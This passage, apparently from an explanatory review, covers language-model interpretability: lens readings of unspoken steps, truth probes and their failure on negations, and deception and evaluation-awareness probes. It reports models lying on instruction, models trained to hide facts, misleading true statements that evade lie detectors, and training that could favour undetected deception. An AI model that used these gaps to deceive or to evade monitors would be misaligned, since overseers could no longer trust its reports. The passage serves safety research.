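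In another experiment, the model had to count the characters in a line of text and give the first letter of the number. It correctly answered "F" for 46. When the researchers replaced the digits for the forties with those for the sixties, it answered "S". "46" doesn't begin with F, so the model had to convert the number to its English name. This fits a number concept better than a silent word, although the lens also showed number words, which the model could have produced from the digits.

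After the model had read only "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The model probably wasn't about to output all of these words. Together they may represent what the model associates with a shark, much like the topics in CLIP.

Homonyms would be a better test. Each token has only one direction at a given layer, so if "bat" is a single token, the animal and the baseball bat share a direction. Researchers could insert this direction into one question about an animal's legs and another about sports equipment. If the model answers the first about the animal and the second about the baseball bat, the direction probably represents the word, and the rest of the activity determines the meaning. If it gives facts about the animal in both answers, the direction is closer to a concept.

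Gurnee and colleagues also recorded the model's activity when it was asked to talk about various things, and split that activity into a part made of up to 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation. But when the model was asked to name something it was thinking of, swapping the token part for another item's brought the new item into the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what the model represents about a thing therefore isn't closely tied to a word, though its reports depend largely on the part that is.

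The model can also use the same information without the word. In one experiment, researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question. When asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. This is a clear case of what Ritchie and colleagues warn about, because a decoder could have found the label in the continuation task even though the model didn't need it there.

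People's conscious thoughts can include images as well as words, such as a picture that pops into someone's head, an example from Anthropic's plain-language summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model's workspace may be verbal because the model can only output tokens. They predict that models able to generate images could also develop a visual part of the workspace. If researchers found one, they could repeat the comparison of word, concept and image in a system they can change directly.

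The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the experiments changed while they were writing their commentary, partly in response to their questions. Lens readings for openly available models are online, so researchers outside Anthropic can examine the method on those models.

### Activations described in sentences

The lens shows only single tokens, which express some concepts crudely. The concept of a prompt injection, a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to combine them. The lens also doesn't show how the items it lists relate to one another.

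Other tools produce longer descriptions. One copies the activity into a new prompt and has the same model describe it. Dumas and colleagues used a simple version to check their translation experiment. Their new prompt repeated items such as "king" so that the model would name whatever the copied activity represented. The results agreed with those from patching.

Researchers can also train a second model to answer questions about the activity. In a third method, one model describes the activity h in text, and another tries to reconstruct it from the text alone. Training reduces the error

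‖h − h′‖²,

where h′ is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important should make the error larger.

All of these methods use a language model, which can produce a plausible sentence from very little information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the resulting descriptions may contain details with no basis in the activity they describe. The brain decoders that write sentences have the same weakness.

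Even simple tools can add information that isn't in the activity they read. The tuned lens, an older method, learns to predict the model's final output from its middle layers. On questions with an unspoken step, it tended to show the answer too early and miss the step. If a describing model learns the same way, it may output "eight" at a layer where the activity contains only "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the model's reports about itself by telling it that a thought might have been inserted into its activity, then starting its reply with a claim to have detected one. When nothing had been inserted, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, so the answer may have come from real activity. When the researchers inserted a direction, such as the one for "lightning", the model named it correctly in most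 trials.

The report therefore depended on the activity, but the statement that someone had inserted a thought was false. One part of a sentence can come from the activity and another from how the question was asked.

Researchers could check descriptions one phrase at a time. Suppose a tool describes some activity as "a spider in a kitchen". If they swap the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the first part of the description should change. If they delete "in a kitchen" and the activity can be reconstructed from the description just as well, that phrase probably came from the describing model. They should also test a paraphrase of the whole description, because describing and reconstructing models trained together could use odd wording as a code that people would misread.

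### What interventions can and can't settle

Researchers who study a network can record every unit, without the noise and mixing of signals that make EEG and fMRI hard to interpret. They can give the network the same input thousands of times and change its activations along one direction while leaving the rest alone. Stimulating neurons in a monkey's brain also tests what effect a brain state has, but it affects many cells at once.

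Researchers can also block one route through the network to see whether an effect depends on it. In an experiment with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped everything about the unspoken step except the part made of token directions. This changed the answer in 28% of trials. When they also held the relevant token directions at their original values, so that later layers couldn't reintroduce the new concept through them, the rate fell to 6%. No experiment on pictures and words in people has had nearly this much control.

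A swap might succeed only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6", in which case the model wouldn't need to work out how many legs an ant has. To check this, the researchers compared swaps at different layers. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the direction for that step probably does more than supply part of the answer.

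Strong interventions may also create activity that never occurs in normal use. If a model gives China's capital after a double-strength swap, it can use the inserted direction to produce that answer, but it may rely on the direction less when it answers an ordinary question.

When researchers replace "spider" with "ant", they change several things at once: the name, the kind of animal, the number of legs and whatever else the model associates with the animal. The new answer shows that at least one of these matters. To find out which, they would need to test homonyms and synonyms, as in the experiments on people.

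Failed swaps are also ambiguous. The swaps did badly for number words, and Gurnee and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The model may calculate with small numbers without using the token directions, or it may represent those numbers in directions that don't line up with any single token.

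## What is a truth or deception probe tracking?

Researchers often monitor a language model by using a *probe* to read its internal activity without changing it. A probe is a small classifier that learns from this activity much as a brain decoder learns from EEG. It could work as a lie detector if it showed when a model was outputting a statement while treating it as false. But as with the label "circle", predicting the label "true" correctly doesn't establish what the probe is tracking.

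### From sentences to scores

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain how to train a truth probe. Researchers give the model sentences they have marked as true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They record the activity of one layer at the last word, because information flows only forward and the activity at earlier words can't reflect the whole sentence. Like the linear decoders for EEG, the probe turns this activity into a weighted sum s and outputs "true" when s is above zero.

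To find the weights, researchers minimise an error. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which is about probes for sabotage, uses the average over all training examples of

log(1 + e^(−ys)),

where y is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. A true sentence with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the total, while a false sentence with the same score adds 2.13, so training pushes the false sentence's score down. The language model itself stays the same.

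In simple sentences, truth usually goes together with other things.

| Sentence | True? | Would many people agree? | Likely in ordinary text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tripoli is a city in Libya" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Rome is the name of a country" | no | no | no |
| "Bats are blind" | no | yes | yes |
| "Tripoli isn't a city in Norway" | yes | yes | no |

A probe trained only on sentences like those about Libya and Rome could track any of the three columns. It could also track what the model treats as true, which differs from the truth wherever the model has learned a mistake. Or it could track an accidental pattern in the dataset, such as true sentences being slightly longer than false ones.

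### Random labels as a control

A probe can also score well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that could learn that "walk" is a verb without using any grammar in the model's activity. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

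Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. Other researchers had compared probes to thermometers.

Selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74% accuracy on the random labels, only about 20 percentage points below its result on the real ones. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activity contains nothing about random labels. The activity for a word usually shows which word it is, and a probe can learn to connect each word with its random label.

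A control can also test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activity copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activity from early steps helps more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a step comes. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among recordings from the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels.

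For a truth probe, the equivalent would be to compare true and false sentences that people are equally inclined to believe. Testing the probe on random labels can't replace this comparison, because popular belief isn't random and a probe that tracked it could still have high selectivity.

### Facts and their negations

Azaria and Mitchell wanted a probe that wasn't tied to one subject. They collected sentences on six topics, including animals, companies and inventions, trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with the model LLaMA 30B and one more dataset, and their probes were right 69% to 97% of the time. On scientific facts, accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer.

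Then they tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true, so the probes' accuracy of 37% to 41% was worse than guessing.

Suppose, for example, that the model's activity contains one number for whether a sentence is true and another for whether the things it mentions belong together, each 1 for yes and −1 for no. In sentences without "not", the two numbers are always equal, so training on those sentences can't separate them. Say the probe gives the first number a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2.

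| Sentence | True, belong together | Score | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The earth orbits the sun" | (1, 1) | 3 | true |
| "The earth orbits Mars" | (−1, −1) | −3 | false |
| "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" | (−1, 1) | 1 | true (wrong) |
| "The earth doesn't orbit Mars" | (1, −1) | −1 | false (wrong) |

Levinstein and Herrmann next added the scientific facts in their original form and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose to only between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training sentences.

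That seems right about these probes, but it doesn't show that the model's activity lacks information about truth. If Levinstein and Herrmann used all the datasets in full, negated sentences made up about 3% of the training data, so a probe could fit the data well without classifying the negated sentences correctly. The two expect that more negations would produce better probes, but they doubt that supervised training solves the general problem. Some newer probes deal with negation directly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes one that uses two directions to separate truth from whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

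Testing a probe on a new topic is like testing a picture decoder on words. If the probe succeeds, it can't be relying on anything specific to the training topics, such as the names of animals, but it could still be tracking anything the topics have in common. Transfer between topics rules out far fewer explanations than transfer from pictures to words, because sentences about animals and companies are all short English statements written for the same purpose.

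### Looking for knowledge without labels

People can't label sentences correctly when they don't know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore developed a method that needs no labels. It starts with pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers average the activity for the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from the activity for each one. They do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

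The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term is small when at least one probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

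Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way. Across ten datasets and five models, their method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't fall. This is good evidence that the method wasn't just predicting the model's output.

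Consistency doesn't rule out that a probe is tracking popular belief, which is mostly consistent too. Someone who agrees that bats are blind will usually deny that bats can see. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency can't guarantee that a method has found truth. They leave open whether language models have beliefs, since tracking the truth may help a system achieve other goals, and they regard the question as largely empirical.

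### Banana or shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the method can find something unrelated to knowledge. They gave the language model Chinchilla two versions of each film review, one that called the review positive and one that called it negative. They added "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half.

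In the table, p⁺ is the probability that the "positive" version is true, and p⁻ is the probability that the "negative" version is true. One imaginary probe tracks the review and the other tracks the added word.

| Review | Added word | Probe that tracks the review (p⁺, p⁻) | Probe that tracks the word (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | Banana | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| favourable | Shed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
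| unfavourable | Banana | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| unfavourable | Shed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In every row, both probes have an error of exactly zero, so the training rule does not favor either. The probe that tracks the word classifies two of the four reviews correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the same is true of any yes-or-no property of the questions. The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will produce them, so the researchers trained 50 probes from different random starting values. With the added words, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the model's activity still contained the information about the reviews.

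Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", so the researchers also tested a more natural addition. They told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone agreed with, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may detect only whether two words match, rather than Alice's opinion, because the version that agrees with Alice contains the same word twice ("Alice thinks it is positive … I think it is positive"). Replacing "Alice thinks it is positive" with "Alice loved it" would help to separate her opinion from the repeated word.

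In a further experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always misclassified companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns's method gave her wrong answer for companies, while mostly classifying other topics correctly. This is harder to explain by repeated words, because the prompt didn't include her answer to the question. Two simpler unsupervised methods, however, mostly gave the right answer.

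### Lying on instruction and lying after training

Researchers train a deception probe on honest and deceptive replies, so they have to decide which replies are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench dataset, where a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. A probe could match this label by tracking the instruction, the wrong answer or an intention to deceive.

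Changing the style of the replies rules out some simpler explanations for a probe's accuracy. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on replies in eight styles, including pirate talk and academic prose. It also compares each probe with a classifier that is given only the text. If that classifier does equally well, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything hidden in the model.

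*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports one of the most thorough comparisons. It defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. In the first test, 31 models answered trivia questions under instructions that led them either to be honest or to lie. The models could answer these questions correctly under a neutral prompt. The second test used models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One acted as if the user were a woman, for example by choosing feminine endings in French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

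They tested two kinds of probe. An older one, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was trained on statements of fact paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. A new one reads the model's activity as it answers "Did you lie?". The table gives their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The trivia scores are for the base models, before the researchers trained them to hide things.

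| Probe | Told to lie about trivia | Told to hide the user's gender | Trained to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| older probe | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The older probe failed even when the model had explicit instructions to hide the user's gender, so training can't be the only reason for its failure. It may track false statements about the world and miss false denials of knowledge. The "Did you lie?" probe worked when the instructions were in the prompt but did worse once training had replaced them, possibly because it partly tracks the instruction to lie.

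The older probe's scores still carried some information on the trained models. A randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest reply 75% of the time, down from 91% for trivia. So the threshold was part of the problem, as in the earlier example where every printed word added 3 to a decoder's score.

False alarms depend on the threshold too. Researchers often set it so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies at that rate. Cooney and colleagues later found an apparent mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. If 10 of 10,000 replies were lies, a probe with these rates would catch about seven of them and flag about 100 honest replies.

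The lie labels are uncertain. To show that a trained model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it outputs, which requires a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues looked for the belief in the model's written reasoning. This method favours detectors that also read the reasoning. A second language model that did so reached 0.82 on the trained models.

One part of Liars' Bench counts a wrong answer to a dangerous question as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. An automated checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies from one model, compared with 13% of the honest replies. The checker can make mistakes, but some of the supposed lies may be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks as wrong.

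### Recognising a test

Developers also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave better in tests than in real use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes to detect this, using six datasets and 80 layers. They compared the best probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied similar probes to models of different sizes and found that the signal follows a regular trend with size. But larger models may also be better at recognising the typical format of a test.

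Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two. She took multiple-choice and maths questions from standard tests, and ordinary requests that people had sent to a chatbot. She had a language model rewrite some of the requests in the format of a test. For informal tests, she used opening lines from a dataset of dialogues. The table shows how often probes classified each kind of prompt as a test.

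| Prompts | Probe trained on standard tests and ordinary requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| standard tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| informal tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ordinary requests in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way tracked the test format almost perfectly. Neither length nor formal language explains this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the training prompts, and the probe rarely fired on requests written in an academic tone without that format.

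Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the difference between tests and real use if the training data include all four kinds of prompt. The evidence for this is weaker, because she tested the second probe on new prompts from the same four sources. The probe could have learned to recognise each prompt's source, and "test" would then mean "from a standard test or from the dialogues", which is a case of the disjunction problem. The opening lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and it isn't obvious that a model would represent the first line of a conversation as a test.

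Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from well-known safety tests as ordinary use. The probes may miss unfamiliar kinds of tests, or the model may have represented these harmful requests as real. In the second case, the probes could be reading the model's representation correctly even though the prompts were tests.

Other researchers match the prompts more closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same style, length and topic, which differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This removes differences in format but makes differences in wording a bigger concern. If one prompt in a pair mentions a benchmark, the probe might track the word "benchmark" instead of the model's recognition that someone is testing it.

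*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether probes can predict if a specially built model will output a certain marker, so the labels depend on the model's behaviour. The best of ten probes scored a randomly chosen case with the marker higher than one without it 66% of the time (median across four datasets). Directions built from contrasting prompts got medians of 45% to 56%, close to chance, although one of them reached 93% on a single dataset and would have looked excellent if tested only there.

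### Can a probe be useful if nobody knows what it tracks?

Defenders of probes can reply that monitoring doesn't require an answer to these questions. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they will be one useful tool among several. They consider the strong hope far out of reach and the weak hope plausible. A probe that detects general misbehaviour instead of lying is good enough for the weak hope, because developers want to prevent the misbehaviour anyway.

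This position is reasonable as long as what the probe tracks keeps occurring together with what developers care about. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, studied a case where it doesn't. He found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false. For example, a seller who knows a used car has been in an accident might, when asked about accidents, reply that the previous owner never reported any.

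Suppose one probe tracks falsehood and another tracks the intention to deceive. Both flag 73% of ordinary lies and 1% of honest replies. The deception probe also flags 73% of true statements meant to mislead, but the falsehood probe flags only 1% of them.

| 100 deceptive replies | Caught by the falsehood probe | Caught by the deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 73 | 73 |
| 90 lies, 10 misleading truths | about 66 | 73 |
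| 10 lies, 90 misleading truths | about 8 | 73 |

The two probes look identical on a dataset that contains only lies. A developer could use either without knowing what it tracks, but couldn't predict how well it would work on a model that misleads mostly with true statements.

The test-recognition probe trained in the usual way has a similar weakness. A multiple-choice quiz that a teacher pastes into a chatbot would probably trigger it, while a safety test that looks like an ordinary conversation probably wouldn't. Developers would particularly want to know whether a model had recognised that kind of safety test.

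Developers could look for these failures by testing a probe on misleading truths and disguised tests before relying on it. If the probe fails, they can train a new one on half of the difficult cases and test it on the other half, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* does to estimate the best achievable score. Success would show that the model's activity contains something that separates these cases, though the new probe might rely on a pattern peculiar to that dataset. The model also might not use this information, a question that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines for probes of instructed deception.

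Even a probe that passes such tests may stop working if developers use it in training. Penalising a model whenever the probe flags a reply could teach it to stop deceiving, but could also favour kinds of deception that the probe misses. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, but regard doing so as an important next step.
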